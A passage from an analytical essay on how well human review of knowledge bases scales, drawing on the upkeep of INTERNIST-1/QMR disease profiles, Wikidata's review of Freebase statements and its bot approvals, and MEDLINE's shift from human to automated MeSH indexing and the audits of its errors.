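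Miller concludes that any individuals with enough clinical expertise could be expected to produce the same disease descriptions if they used standard methods. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the study covered only one disease and did not test the literature search, as the project had already selected the articles. The study does give some support to the view that review can scale when people arrange the work for it, since the internists agreed without Myers to settle their differences. If experts can write similar profiles from the same papers, a project can divide the work among many of them without filling the knowledge base with personal opinions.

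### How fast a checked profile went out of date

Profiles still needed updating after they were approved. Dario Giuse, Nunzia Giuse and Miller (1995), in *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base*, measured how much existing profiles needed to change. Five physicians who had not helped to develop the knowledge base independently updated 15 profiles between them. A review group then modified each update to produce a final version, which served as the standard, and the study counted every difference between it and the old profile.

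The updates changed 16% of entries. At 85 findings per profile, that would be about 200 changes. The physicians and the review group most often altered a frequency or added an entry. Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms, signs or facts from the patient's history. The main reason was new evidence in the medical literature, but the physicians cited articles from as far back as 1944, so some changes may have corrected old omissions.

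Miller estimates from decades of upkeep that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1–3% a year. At 3% a year, 16% of a profile would change in just under six years, and at 1% it would take about 17. The project's policy was to review the literature on each disease afresh every five to ten years, and between 5% and 26% of a profile would change in that time at the same rates. Miller's estimate is therefore compatible with the 16% figure. The two are not fully independent, because Miller worked on the 1995 study, and they measure slightly different things, since the study counted any difference at all.

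The share of entries that changed also varied widely between profiles, averaging 16% but reaching 95% in one. A project that scheduled upkeep by the average would have left that profile badly out of date while physicians rechecked others that were still accurate.

Making changes to the knowledge base would take less work than finding out which changes were needed. If 1–3% of the 51,000 findings changed each year, there would be roughly 500 to 1,500 changes to make. At two hours each, they would occupy between half a person and one and a half people full time. To find those changes, the project would have to review its 600 diseases. Reviewing each one every five to ten years would mean 60 to 120 reviews a year. If each review took two to four weeks, as a new profile did, the work would require between 2.4 and 9.6 full-time people. Updating a profile is presumably quicker than starting one,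 but finding the changes would still take longer even if each review took half that time.

By 1991 the project's researchers were describing the future of medical expert systems as "bleak" unless somebody found efficient ways to build and maintain knowledge bases. The word comes from a grant summary published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and grant applicants have a reason to stress how serious a problem is. But the 1995 results partly support them, because a sixth of the entries needed changing, which could happen without any reviewer making a mistake.

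The project also reduced upkeep by leaving out treatment. Miller notes that the best treatment for a disease changes with a half-life of a few years, while the findings in untreated patients change over decades or centuries. If entries had a half-life of five years, about 13% would need changing every year. With 51,000 entries and two hours per change, that would take six to seven people working full time, not counting the time spent finding out what had changed.

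In the mid-1980s the project's computer scientist, Harry Pople, wanted disease profiles to describe severity and progression over time. Myers tried to add this information but became frustrated, partly because few published case series recorded it. He said he had already spent a person-decade on the knowledge base and did not have another person-century left in his lifetime. Pople and Myers went separate ways, and QMR kept the simpler profiles because the more detailed ones took too much work to source and enter.

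### What a source was worth

The table compares the estimates. The last column shows how many full-time people it would take to write and check a million entries a year at each project's average rate.

| Knowledge base | Person-years | Entries | Time per entry | People needed for a million entries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, 1995 | 100 | 1 million | 12 minutes | 100 |
| Cyc, later total | 2,000 | 30 million | 8 minutes | 67 |
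| INTERNIST-1/QMR | 50 | 51,000 | 2 hours | 980 |

A medical finding in INTERNIST-1 took ten to fifteen times as long as an assertion in Cyc. The comparison is imperfect because a finding also includes two numbers and the 50 person-years include upkeep, but much of the gap comes from the reading required by INTERNIST-1's rule about published sources. Such a rule would have taken a lot of time to follow in Cyc and been nearly useless. A citation for "animals have heads" would not make anyone more confident that they do, and Lenat remarks that such assertions are unlikely to appear even in children's books.

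In medicine, the sources were valuable because they let people who had not built the knowledge base update it, as the five physicians did in the 1995 study. They also gave the team a way to settle disputes. When the program misdiagnosed a well-documented case, the person maintaining the knowledge base, usually Myers, performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system". If the knowledge base had a gap, Myers filled it only with findings from the literature. This kept the team from adjusting numbers just to make the program get its test cases right.

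Sources could also show when an approved entry needed another review. Physicians first recognized Legionnaires' disease in 1976–77, when the literature held only scattered reports of individual patients. Larger case series appeared around 1979, and Myers rewrote the disease's profile from scratch in 1980. A record of approval alone would not have shown that the earlier profile's evidence was weak.

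Reviewers of machine proposals may need only a few minutes per proposal if they already know the answer, as Cyc's ontologists did. If they have to find the evidence themselves, each review takes closer to INTERNIST-1's two hours. At that rate, the million proposals a year in the earlier hypothetical case would need about a thousand people. If a manager allows only 8 minutes for a review that requires finding evidence, reviewers will judge the claim by whether it sounds right.

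Neither project's record measures reviewer fatigue directly. The drop in output when Cyc's teams grew has other explanations, and Myers's frustration with the amount of work ahead doesn't show that he was checking less carefully. In *Medical Knowledge Base Acquisition*, Giuse, Bankowitz and colleagues (1989) examined how the ten newest QMR profiles changed during expert review. That comparison captures only the errors reviewers corrected, while fatigue would show up in the errors they overlooked. The 1995 study has a similar limit because it treated its review group's judgments as the correct answers, so it could not detect the group's own errors.

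### Disease profiles that machines write

Language models can now draft the profiles that once took a contributor weeks. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, two experts in clinical phenotyping, the systematic description of patients' symptoms and signs, rated AI-written profiles of four randomly chosen diseases and reports on the same diseases from NORD, an American organization for rare disorders. The experts didn't know the source of each text, so they couldn't rate it higher or lower just because a machine had written it. They scored each text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, usefulness and specificity. Such scores can help someone choose between two ways of producing profiles, but they don't show which finding is wrong in a profile that scores 4, so they can't replace the kind of review Myers's seminar carried out.

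The Monarch Initiative's *Clinical review instructions* ask clinicians to mark anything in its disease records that is wrong, overstated, out of date or implausible. A comment of "WRONG" with a few words of explanation is enough. This makes good use of an expert's time, because somebody else can look for the supporting paper. The instructions describe gaps and omissions as "nearly as important" as errors.

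Machine drafts may also save the least time on finding gaps. Suppose a model drafts a profile of 85 findings and cites two papers for each, and a physician needs ten minutes to confirm that the papers support the finding. Checking the whole profile would take about 14 hours, compared with an average of 167 hours to build one for INTERNIST-1. The physician would catch false claims and bad citations, but not findings that the model had left out. INTERNIST-1's contributors found those by reading 50 to 250 articles, and a physician who has to repeat that reading will save much less time than the difference between 14 and 167 hours.

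## Wikidata: 14 million proposals and 90,000 decisions

In 2015 Wikidata's volunteers had 14 million statements to review, compared with the roughly 85 findings a physician checks in a machine's draft of a disease profile. The statements came from Freebase, a public knowledge base that Google had bought in 2010 and decided in 2014 to close. Google offered the contents to Wikidata. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016), written mostly by Google employees, describes the transfer.

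The transfer is more direct evidence about review than Cyc or INTERNIST-1, because software prepared each statement and a volunteer only had to accept or reject it.

### Why Wikidata refused a bulk upload

Programs were making about 200,000 edits a day on Wikidata in early 2016, and at that rate they could have added all 14 million statements in ten weeks. The volunteers discussed a direct import but decided that Freebase was not accurate enough. For example, Freebase classed the city of Boston as a person and gave a country code to the small French town of Saint-Martin, presumably because a Caribbean territory of the same name has one.

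Wikidata also expects most statements to cite a source, and Freebase had rarely recorded where its facts came from. Google tried to find sources with Knowledge Vault, its project for extracting facts from web pages. The facts were usually accurate and the pages usually stated them, but many pages were on social networks, shopping sites or file-sharing services, which Wikidata does not accept as reliable. The team had to blacklist some websites.

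Contributors would also have had to maintain the new statements, updating them as the world changed and removing vandalism. In mid-2015, Wikidata had about 6,000 active contributors and 66 million statements, or about 11,000 statements per contributor. The migration team thought that adding too many statements at once would overwhelm the contributors and weaken their sense that the data was theirs.

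Most of Freebase's 3 billion facts never reached the volunteers. Software matched only 9.5% of Freebase topics to Wikidata items, mainly by looking for shared links to Wikipedia articles. People quickly matched about 360 properties, such as "place of birth", by hand, and each match determined how to convert an average of nearly 40,000 of the statements that eventually went to reviewers. After the team removed duplicates and facts that Wikidata already had, 14 million statements remained, enough to enlarge Wikidata by 21%.

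### One click per statement

Volunteers reviewed the statements with the Primary Sources Tool, an add-on to Wikidata's pages. On the page for the album *Cause of Death*, for example, the tool showed "death metal" on a blue background as the proposed genre, beside links to approve or reject the claim. Approving the claim added it to Wikidata immediately. Each proposed reference had its own pair of links, so a statement with three references could take four clicks, and the page reloaded after each click.

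By January 2016 more than a hundred users had made about 90,000 decisions. Wikidata's GitHub repository for the tool dates from March 11, 2015. By April 28 the tool had a project page, which Google's Jason Douglas linked to in the mailing-list thread *Freebase Information* (Langlois, 2015). So by mid-January volunteers had been using it for eight and a half to ten months, making an average of 290 to 340 decisions a day. At that pace, clearing the rest of the queue would have taken 110 to 130 years.

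In the same thread, another user calculated that importing all of Freebase at one click a second would take 93 years. At their actual pace, the volunteers would have needed even longer to review the small part of Freebase that reached them.

Reviewers then picked up the pace, to about 500 approvals and 150 rejections a day, according to slides that Pellissier Tanon and colleagues presented in April 2016. The totals by then were 137,000 approvals and 30,000 rejections, so reviewers had approved 82% of the proposals they decided on. Ten users had made about three-quarters of the approvals.

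The 82% doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers approved. The other 18% is not an estimate of how much of the queue was wrong, because reviewers could skip any statement they were unsure about. The ten busiest users averaged about 10,000 approvals each, or about 25 a day over the tool's first 13 months. That pace would have left plenty of time to read each statement, though they may well have worked in bursts.

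Some of the recorded decisions may not be what the reviewer intended. In Meta-Wiki's *Grants:IEG/StrepHit*, a 2016 application for money to rebuild the tool, one supporter complained that the approve and reject buttons often swapped places.

### What became of the queue

The applicants had built StrepHit, a program that had extracted more than 2.6 million facts from 1.8 million web pages. They had a direct interest in the tool because StrepHit's output was now in it too, waiting for the same reviewers (Fossati, 2016, *StrepHit IEG renewal*).

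On July 19, 2016, the tool held 16.5 million statements, and reviewers had decided on 231,707 of them, or 1.4%. Since April, the total had grown by about 2 million and reviewers had made about 65,000 decisions, or roughly one for every 30 new statements. They were still making about 670 decisions a day, but at that rate they would have needed another 66 years to finish, even if no more statements arrived.

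The application was for $50,630 over one year. One of its measures of success was 25,000 more decisions, but reviewers were already making that many about every five weeks.

Wikidata's *Primary sources tool* describes the planned redesign. Reviewers could select statements on a subject they knew, such as chemical compounds. They would also see a preview of the source, with the relevant passage highlighted where possible, and the tool could block approval until they had opened the source. This requirement would have slowed rubber-stamping, though a reviewer can open a page without reading it.

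The new version then needed a code review. Its deployment request on Wikimedia Phabricator has no target date because the grant had already ended. In January 2019 a developer was still arguing there with a colleague about why nobody had reviewed the code. Wikidata has kept the tool switched off since December 2023.

Some Freebase data entered Wikidata without item-by-item review. Freebase had a set of 1.6 million facts that people had already curated, and about 250,000 of these were new to Wikidata and ready to convert. By early 2016 the migration team had started using a bot, a program that edits automatically, to upload the simpler ones, such as dates of birth. The team had been able to turn only a small part of Freebase into Wikidata statements, so *Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) cannot be right when it states in a footnote that Wikidata later imported all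 of Freebase. Its count of approved bot tasks does include four that drew on Freebase.

### Whether reviewers ran out of time or interest

Hardly anyone used the tool, which could explain the slow pace regardless of how much people can review. The grant application called the tool "frustrating and almost unusable", and Google's developers had said they had no time to fix it.

The numbers mostly support this. In February 2016, people made about 80,000 edits a day on Wikidata, over a hundred times the number of decisions they made in the tool. At one decision per edit, the same effort would have cleared the queue in six months. In April 2016, the tool showed users about 4,000 items a day, but they made only 650 decisions a day, so they usually looked at an item and moved on without deciding.

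Paying people to do the checks would not have been very expensive either. If a check takes 30 seconds, which is a guess and probably optimistic, 14 million checks take about 117,000 hours, or 58 person-years. At the grant application's labor rate of €21.55 an hour, that is €2.5 million. At 8 minutes each, the average for a Cyc assertion, the cost would be about €40 million.

But on a volunteer project, the hours spent on review depend largely on whether volunteers find it interesting. People had chosen to make the 80,000 daily edits, and Wikidata could not reassign them to a review queue. If a redesigned tool had increased the pace tenfold, to 6,700 decisions a day, reviewers could have finished the existing queue in under seven years, but they would still have fallen behind in the spring of 2016, when about 20,000 new statements were arriving each day.

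Poor references are a less convincing explanation. Reviewers approved most of the statements they decided on, though they may have skipped those with the worst sources. A bad reference does slow review, because the reviewer has to look for a better one, and that starts to resemble the literature searches behind INTERNIST-1. But Wikidata did not hold its other content to a high standard. In *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues sampled 2,586 English-language references to outside websites from Wikidata in October 2016 and found that only 61% were both relevant and authoritative.

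The Freebase queue partly supports the bottleneck forecast. Review fell far behind, as predicted, but there is no sign that reviewers responded by approving everything. They mostly left, and many statements that were probably correct stayed out of Wikidata along with the wrong ones.

### Approving a bot instead of its edits

Piscopo and colleagues also found that one link, to a US Census Bureau file, accounted for 512 of the references in their sample. The link had started to redirect to a page without the data, and this alone explains about half of the bad references. Errors in a knowledge base often come in batches like this, so one decision can sometimes deal with a whole batch. Wikidata's other forms of review differ in how far they make use of that:

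| Method | What a person judges | What one judgment covers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary Sources Tool | A proposed statement or reference | One addition |
| Bot approval | A task, its operator and some test edits | Every edit the bot makes for that task |
| Patrolling | An edit that is already live | One edit |
| Vandalism classifier | An edit that software has flagged | One edit, while the unflagged ones go unread |
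| Constraint check | A rule, then the items that break it | Every use of a property, for the rule |
| Matching game | A suggested match or tag | One addition |

Anyone who wants to run a bot on Wikidata has to apply for permission. The operator describes the task and often makes 50 to 250 test edits. Other editors discuss whether Wikidata needs the task and whether the bot does it properly. After approval, the bot can edit in bulk, and the operator needs new approval only if the task changes substantially.

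Farda-Sarbas and colleagues studied 681 of these requests, from October 2012 to mid-2018. Editors approved 600 (88%), with an average of five people taking part in each discussion. If bots made 200,000 edits a day throughout that period, which is a rough assumption, each approval covered about 700,000 edits. The number is more certain for one well-documented bot, which had added about 1.4 million references to two biology websites by October 2016. That was ten times as many additions as reviewers had approved in the Primary Sources Tool by April 2016.

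Because so much depends on each approval, the test edits matter a great deal. Suppose 1% of a bot's edits are wrong. If the test edits are a random selection and reviewers check all of them perfectly, the chance that they see no errors is 0.99ⁿ for n test edits, which is 61% for 50 edits and 8% for 250. A bot that passed and then made 700,000 edits would add 7,000 errors. In practice the operator chooses the test edits, so reviewers are even less likely to see an error if the hard cases come later.

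The discussion process worked as intended for one disputed request, in which Phenobot's operator wanted to correct species names using a database that other editors did not trust. The bot introduced errors, and editors asked for its changes to be undone. Another disputed request was for ImplicatorBot, which would have added facts that follow from existing ones, for example that a woman's daughter has a mother. Twenty-one people joined that discussion, more than for any other request. They wanted the task done but worried that the bot would spread vandalism and create a lot of repair work if Wikidata changed its properties. The operator got "sick and tired of the bickering" and withdrew.

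The case of WikiLovesESBot is less reassuring. Nine users had supported its request to add data on Spanish municipalities when somebody asked for opinions from people more active on Wikidata. One of them checked the bot's activity and pointed out that it was blocked, and another noticed that a different user was already working on the same municipalities. The first nine had apparently checked neither point.

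Outright opposition was rare. Of the 81 failed requests, 35 failed because the operator stopped responding and 14 because the operator withdrew. Six failed for lack of consensus and another six over distrust of the operator. Among the approved requests, 85 gave no clear source for their data or named only a local file, although some of these, such as requests to move pages, did not need one. Editors also approved 24 tasks whose purpose Farda-Sarbas and colleagues could not work out from the request. The people in the discussion may have known more than they wrote down, but nobody could later check the bot's work against such a description.

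Bulk additions can also cause problems that can't be seen in any single edit. Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen report in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph* that data on academic publications came to make up more than half of Wikidata's graph, and that in 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation was splitting the graph in two.

Bot approval covers only part of Wikidata's automated editing. Early research found that bots made 88% of edits. By 2023 their share had fallen to nearly half, but people still entered few statements by hand. In the 24 hours to January 2, 2023, only 8.9% of Wikidata's 967,292 edits came through its web pages, and more than half came through QuickStatements, a tool people use to make edits in batches. Someone who uses it from an ordinary account does not need bot approval. Some bots avoid the approval process too. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues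 cite research which found that unidentified bots had made over a million of the edits that Wikidata had counted as human, or 2–3% of them.

### Checking edits that are already live

Pintscher and Saadé put the number of Wikidata editors at 24,000 in *Wikidata Knowledge Graph to Enable Equitable and Validated Generative AI*. If those editors split the patrolling of Wikidata's million daily edits equally, each would have to check about 40 a day, which would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds per edit. Most would presumably rather spend that time on their own edits.

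Automatically marking trusted accounts' edits removes most of this work. Even so, people had marked just under half of the 35 edits left for them in the 2026 Wikidata sample. The sample is so small that the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds, and patrollers may read edits without marking them.

The 2017 vandalism classifier would make patrolling much easier, though it would miss 11% of the vandalism. Such a filter also has to score edits as fast as they arrive. According to a Wikimedia Phabricator ticket about people who edit too fast, editors "can't keep up" and cannot meaningfully review the changes, and ORES, Wikimedia's automated scoring service, has the same problem. Patrollers can therefore lose the filter's help when a large batch comes in and they have the most to read.

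Constraint checks look for statements that break a rule. An editor might specify that only countries and territories should have a country code, and software can then list every item that violates this. Freebase's entry for the French town of Saint-Martin would have been listed. Unlike the rules that curators approve in some biology databases, constraints flag statements but do not write them, so a bad constraint mainly wastes people's time. Like Cyc's check for contradictions, constraints miss errors that break no rule. For example, no constraint will catch a statement that names the wrong town as somebody's birthplace, as long as the town is real.

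Matching games are the tools most similar to the Primary Sources Tool. A player sees one suggestion at a time, such as a tag for what a painting depicts, and accepts or rejects it. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence* describes a game with machine-suggested tags for artworks that helped add more than 7,000 statements, about a twentieth of the number that reviewers of the Freebase data had approved by April 2016. A game may be more pleasant than a queue, which matters if interest limits review, but a player still settles only one suggestion per decision.

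### Edits that language models write

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of large language models to write or rewrite articles. The previous guideline had only ruled out generating new articles from scratch. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own.

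Workload was one reason for Wikipedia's ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports about problems with language models. As with the Freebase upload a decade earlier, volunteers limited their workload by refusing material, including some good material. A ban reduces review work only if reviewers can recognize machine-written text or contributors comply voluntarily.

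The ban does not apply to Wikidata, which makes its own rules. Wikidata's general requirements still cover statements that a language model has extracted. Most kinds of statement need a checkable source, and a bot needs permission for its task. Wikidata's editors have also debated a policy on mass editing. Under the bot process as Farda-Sarbas and colleagues describe it, an operator who used a language model to extract a million statements would need one approval, from about five people who might see 250 of the statements. Somebody who added the same statements through QuickStatements from an ordinary account would not have to go through that process.

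## MEDLINE indexing: how human review was withdrawn over twenty years

MEDLINE is a better test than Wikidata of whether trained, paid reviewers can keep up with a growing workload. Wikidata's volunteers could ignore a dull queue, but MEDLINE's indexers were less free to do so because indexing was their job and the National Library of Medicine paid its contractors by the article. The indexers could not keep up, and between 2002 and 2022 the library cut back human review in steps, until software indexed every article and people checked only some of the results.

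### What indexers do and what the software proposes

MEDLINE's controlled vocabulary, Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), grew from 4,300 headings in 1960 to more than 30,000 in 2022. An article about heart attacks gets the heading "Myocardial Infarction", so a search for that heading finds it even if its authors never used the term. Headings also keep irrelevant articles out of search results. The abstract of a trial that excluded patients with diabetes may mention the disease, but the article should not get a diabetes heading.

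Human indexers read the full text and chose about 13 headings for a typical article. The headings covered the article's central concepts and any other topic it discussed at length, and included "check tags" for basic facts such as the species, sex and age group of the subjects.

Two indexers often choose different headings for the same article. A 1983 study compared pairs of indexers and counted the headings they shared as a percentage of all the headings either used. The figure was 75% for check tags but only 48% for main headings, according to *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017). A program can therefore disagree with a person without being wrong, which makes its accuracy hard to measure.

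The library's program, the Medical Text Indexer, worked from each article's title and abstract. It matched phrases to a medical thesaurus and looked for the closest headings. It also collected the headings of similar articles already in MEDLINE, and a machine-learning component picked out a dozen common check tags. The program then merged and ranked the candidate headings and applied hundreds of handwritten rules. For example, the word "patients" normally triggered the heading "Humans", but not in veterinary journals.

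### Suggestions that indexers could ignore

From 2002, indexers could call up the program's suggestions while they worked. They did so for 16% of articles that year and 62% in 2014. Mork and colleagues argue that contract indexers, who were paid by the article, would have stopped looking at the suggestions if they had not been useful. Their continued use is good evidence that the suggestions saved time, but weaker evidence that the indexing was right, because payment by the article also rewards an indexer who accepts a plausible heading without checking it.

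Aronson, Mork and colleagues (2004) ran an experiment with MEDLINE indexers in which 37% called the suggestions fully helpful and 53% partially helpful, according to Giustini and colleagues. Some complained of vague or mismatched headings. Three years later, Ruiz and Aronson invited all 127 indexers to answer the survey reported in *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System*. Only 48 did, and those who never used the program may have been less likely to reply. The less experienced indexers appeared to rely on the program heavily.

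New indexers had good reason to use the program's suggestions, which showed them headings they did not yet know. The library's staff thought this helped them become productive sooner. Some experienced indexers rarely looked at the suggestions because they worked faster without them. The indexers who used the suggestions most were therefore probably the least able to tell when one was wrong.

Overall, indexers used 70–80% of the program's ten highest-ranked suggestions. An approval rate does not determine the detection rate, which neither survey measured.

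The library measured the program's precision against the headings that indexers chose, and it rose from 30% in 2007 to 60% in 2014. Much of the rise came from shortening the lists of suggestions. Some may have come from indexers agreeing with the program more readily, since they could see its suggestions before they chose. Mork and colleagues do not consider this a bias, because indexers were free to ignore the suggestions.

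*Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing* (Chen, Bullard and Giustini, 2023) avoided the problem by using 20 articles from 2000, before the suggestions existed. For articles in high-impact journals, a 2011 version of the program proposed an average of 16.6 headings, compared with 13.5 chosen by the original indexers. For those in low-impact journals, it proposed 10.2, compared with 11.2. The sample is too small to establish much, but it suggests that a program's results on one group of journals may not carry over to another.

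### Five steps from suggestion to automation

The library started with journals on which the program did well. It reduced what people checked before it reduced how many articles they checked.

| From | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Suggested headings | Indexed every article from the full text |
| 2011 | Drafted the indexing for 14 journals | Corrected every draft |
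| 2017 | Drafted the indexing for journals on trial | Checked every draft, but only against the title and abstract |
| 2019 | Indexed eight journals by itself | Scanned every record at first, then chosen classes and samples |
| 2022 | Indexed all journals | Checked chosen classes and a random sample |
| 2024 | Indexed all journals with a neural network | Checked about a third of records |

In the 2011 arrangement, the library treated the program's headings like a junior indexer's. A person added missing headings and removed wrong ones, and the article then went through the usual second review. Mork and colleagues report that the scheme included 230 journals by 2014, but Giustini and colleagues count 51 by 2015. In the year to November 2014, it covered only 27,068 of 673,125 articles, or 4%.

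The last steps came much faster. Software indexed eight journals without full review in late 2019, 40% of journals in 2021 and all of them in April 2022.

By then the library's workload was growing while its budgets were flattening. It added 734,052 indexed articles to MEDLINE in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023, a rise of 74%. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human indexing cost about $10 and took two to three months per article. At that price, indexing the 2023 articles by hand would have cost $12.8 million, compared with $7.3 million for those of 2013. The growth may not have been steady, since *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson) puts the additions for 2024 at about 912,000.

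In January 2021, 576,735 articles were waiting to be indexed for MEDLINE. Staff at the National Library of Medicine (2024) later put the backlog's peak at more than 850,000. Automation eliminated the backlog and cut the wait for indexing to a day.

### A score that rose when people stopped checking

The library judged the software mainly by its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of the human indexer's headings that the software also found. The score is low if either precision or recall is low.

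F1 was about 0.88 for the journals on trial from 2017, where people checked every draft. Under automatic indexing from 2019, with much the same software, it was about 0.99. *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, which one of the program's developers co-wrote, calls the increase a "false boost" and links it to people reviewing only a small sample. Unchecked articles had no corrections, so they presumably counted as perfect. If they scored 1 and checked articles scored 0.88, an overall score of 0.99 would mean that people were checking about one article in twelve.

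Even 0.88 was probably too high. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) reports that the automatic indexer scored 58% when the library later compared it with human indexing across MEDLINE. Part of the 30-point gap must come from the choice of journals and from reviewers who saw only the title and abstract. But the gap also suggests that people who edit a draft keep headings they would not have chosen and fail to add headings they would have thought of themselves. Automation bias could be the cause, though only a controlled experiment could confirm it.

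The 58% came from a precision of 74% and a recall of 49%. The library had tuned the software to leave out uncertain headings, so it found only about half the headings human indexers had assigned.

### What an outside audit found

Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, four Canadian librarians, began their audit after each had come across oddly indexed articles. They drew 50 random records from each of 20 days in February and March 2023. They included only records labeled "automated", meaning that nobody had reviewed the software's work, and excluded the reviewed ones, labeled "curated". After removing two duplicates, they had 998 records.

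Two librarians independently assessed each record. They first read the title and abstract and wrote down the concepts they would use to search for the article. They then looked at the software's headings and decided whether these covered the concepts. This order kept plausible headings from influencing what they thought the article was about. The library's own reviewers did not have this protection when they edited drafts. Two of the authors settled disagreements without knowing whose judgments they were comparing.

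The librarians excluded 287 records that gave too little information or fell outside clinical health, where they found it hard to identify the main concepts. Of the remaining 711, 377 had adequate indexing and 334 (47%) did not. Some had more than one problem:

| Problem | Records | Share of 711 |
|---|---|---|
| A significant concept had no heading | 307 | 43.2% |
| A heading was too general when a more precise one existed | 68 | 9.6% |
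| A subheading was attached to the wrong heading | 17 | 2.4% |

One of the articles was about flu vaccination after cardiovascular events in Canada. The software assigned headings for influenza, vaccination and Canada, but none for cardiovascular disease. Someone searching by heading for vaccination in heart patients would not have found it.

The sampling error on the 47% is only about four points either way. The librarians' definition of adequate indexing matters more. A record failed if its indexing missed a single concept, and the two librarians assessing it didn't have to agree on what its concepts were. The librarians were also experienced searchers rather than trained indexers.

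The audit had no human-indexed records for comparison. Given how often indexers disagree, human indexing would also have failed this test fairly often, so the 47% doesn't measure the damage automation did. It also doesn't apply to MEDLINE as a whole, because the audit excluded the records that people had checked.

### What review had been worth

Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) compared automated, curated and fully human indexing in *Filtering failure*. They studied a common search filter that medical researchers use to exclude animal studies when gathering evidence from clinical trials. The filter removes articles that have an animal heading but no "Humans" tag, so it can also remove an article about people if the tag is missing.

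Askin and colleagues searched for randomized trials published in 2021 and 2022, took everything the filter removed and looked for human studies among them:

| Indexing | Records removed by the filter | Human studies among them | Randomized clinical trials in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.38%) |
| Curated | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.23%) |
| Human | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.20%) |

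Software indexing that people had reviewed was almost as good as indexing done entirely by people. Without review, the share of wrongly removed clinical trials was about six times as high. This is the most direct evidence of what the library lost by withdrawing review, but the comparison is imperfect. Curators concentrated on particular subjects, such as genes and proteins, so their records may have included fewer clinical trials to lose.

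The 1.38% is a share of the records that the filter removed, most of which were animal studies. The loss as a share of all search results would be smaller. Askin and colleagues apply the figure to all automated records in a set of search results when they warn that the filter could remove one human study for every 100.

### The neural indexer

In April 2024 the library replaced the rule-based software with MTIX, a neural network it had trained on millions of articles indexed by people. Measured against human indexing, F1 rose from 58% to 74%, mainly because recall rose from 49% to 72% with no loss of precision. Check tags improved from 62% to 87%.

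The library also asked indexers to use the full text of 185 articles to examine the disagreements between MTIX and the original human indexing. They judged nearly two-thirds of the software's extra headings to be as good as the original ones or better. About 5% of all its headings were truly wrong, and nearly two-thirds of the headings it left out should have been included. From these judgments, the National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) estimates a true precision of about 90% and a recall of about 77%.

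Those estimates rest on a small check of only the cases where the software and the original indexer disagreed. If both had made the same mistake or missed the same concept, nobody would have noticed.

Outside tests also show improvement, at least on particular kinds of error. Wilson examined all 1,705 records that software had indexed under "Malus", the genus of apple trees, without human review. In 135 of them (7.9%), the article had nothing to do with apples. Most of these used a figure of speech such as "bad apples", and 23 were about the company Apple. All 82 records from the neural indexer, MTIX, were correct. If it had still made mistakes in 5% of cases, roughly the recent rate, it would have had about a 1.5% chance of getting all 82 right. Wilson's data show that all 135 errors came from earlier software, although Giustini and colleagues attribute them to MTIX.

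Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Still a filtering failure?*, repeated the filter study on records indexed by MTIX. Of the 2,285 records the filter removed, 25 (1.1%) were human studies, and none was clinical. The earlier study found 2.2% for human indexing, although its articles came from different years. On this one task, MTIX without human review seems to have done at least as well as people.

Neither test shows how often MTIX misses an article's main concepts, which was the most common fault in the 2023 records. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) described plans to repeat the audit on MTIX records, this time having screeners agree on the concepts first. They had no results to report in June 2026.

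Automation also made part of the system harder to improve. MTIX needs many examples of a heading before it can assign it, and the library no longer indexes enough articles by hand to supply them for new headings. When the library introduced MTIX, it planned to assign new headings by word matching and handwritten rules, much as the old software did. Poux and colleagues had pointed out that automation at UniProt depends on expert-curated entries, and within two years of automating, MEDLINE was limited by a similar dependence on human indexing.

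### Who found the errors

The library's staff said they learned of errors from curators, the public and tests against previously indexed articles. Curators also read a random sample of about 100 articles a day in 2023, roughly 3% of the total. A sample of that proportion would include, on average, about three of the 94 false apples published from 2020 to 2024.

The library had set no error level at which it would act. Staff said that they did not expect performance to decline and that they tested each change thoroughly before introducing it. They had no plans to publish the evaluation of MTIX, because publishing takes a lot of time and they were not staff scientists.

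Much of the public evidence therefore came from users. Librarians shared strange headings on social media under the tag #meshfail, and some went on to audit unreviewed records. Of the 64 publications that Giustini and colleagues reviewed, 42 had a first author at the library, but librarians in Canada and Wisconsin did the audits. They screened thousands of records in all, work the library had once done routinely.

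User reports led to corrections. When the library traced a wrong heading to a bad trigger word in the old software, it changed the rule and corrected similar records. It also kept a list of headings that figures of speech might trigger, and curators reviewed every article that received one. Wilson found 1,705 records with the heading "Malus" that no person had reviewed, so that heading was apparently not on the list. Askin and colleagues noticed that 14 of their automated records had become "curated" during the study, often because someone had added a heading for human subjects.

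But users mostly notice headings that should not be there. An article on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, got the heading "Copper", probably because it abbreviated the condition to CU, the chemical symbol for copper. Anyone looking for papers on copper could see that it didn't belong. When a heading is missing, the article doesn't appear in the search results, so users don't notice the error. Complaints therefore reveal little about missing headings, the fault that the 2023 audit found most often.

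One user noticed that some terms, including "United Kingdom", had become much less common after the switch to automation, a possible sign of missing headings. The library replied that it knew about the issue but had not yet formally analyzed it.

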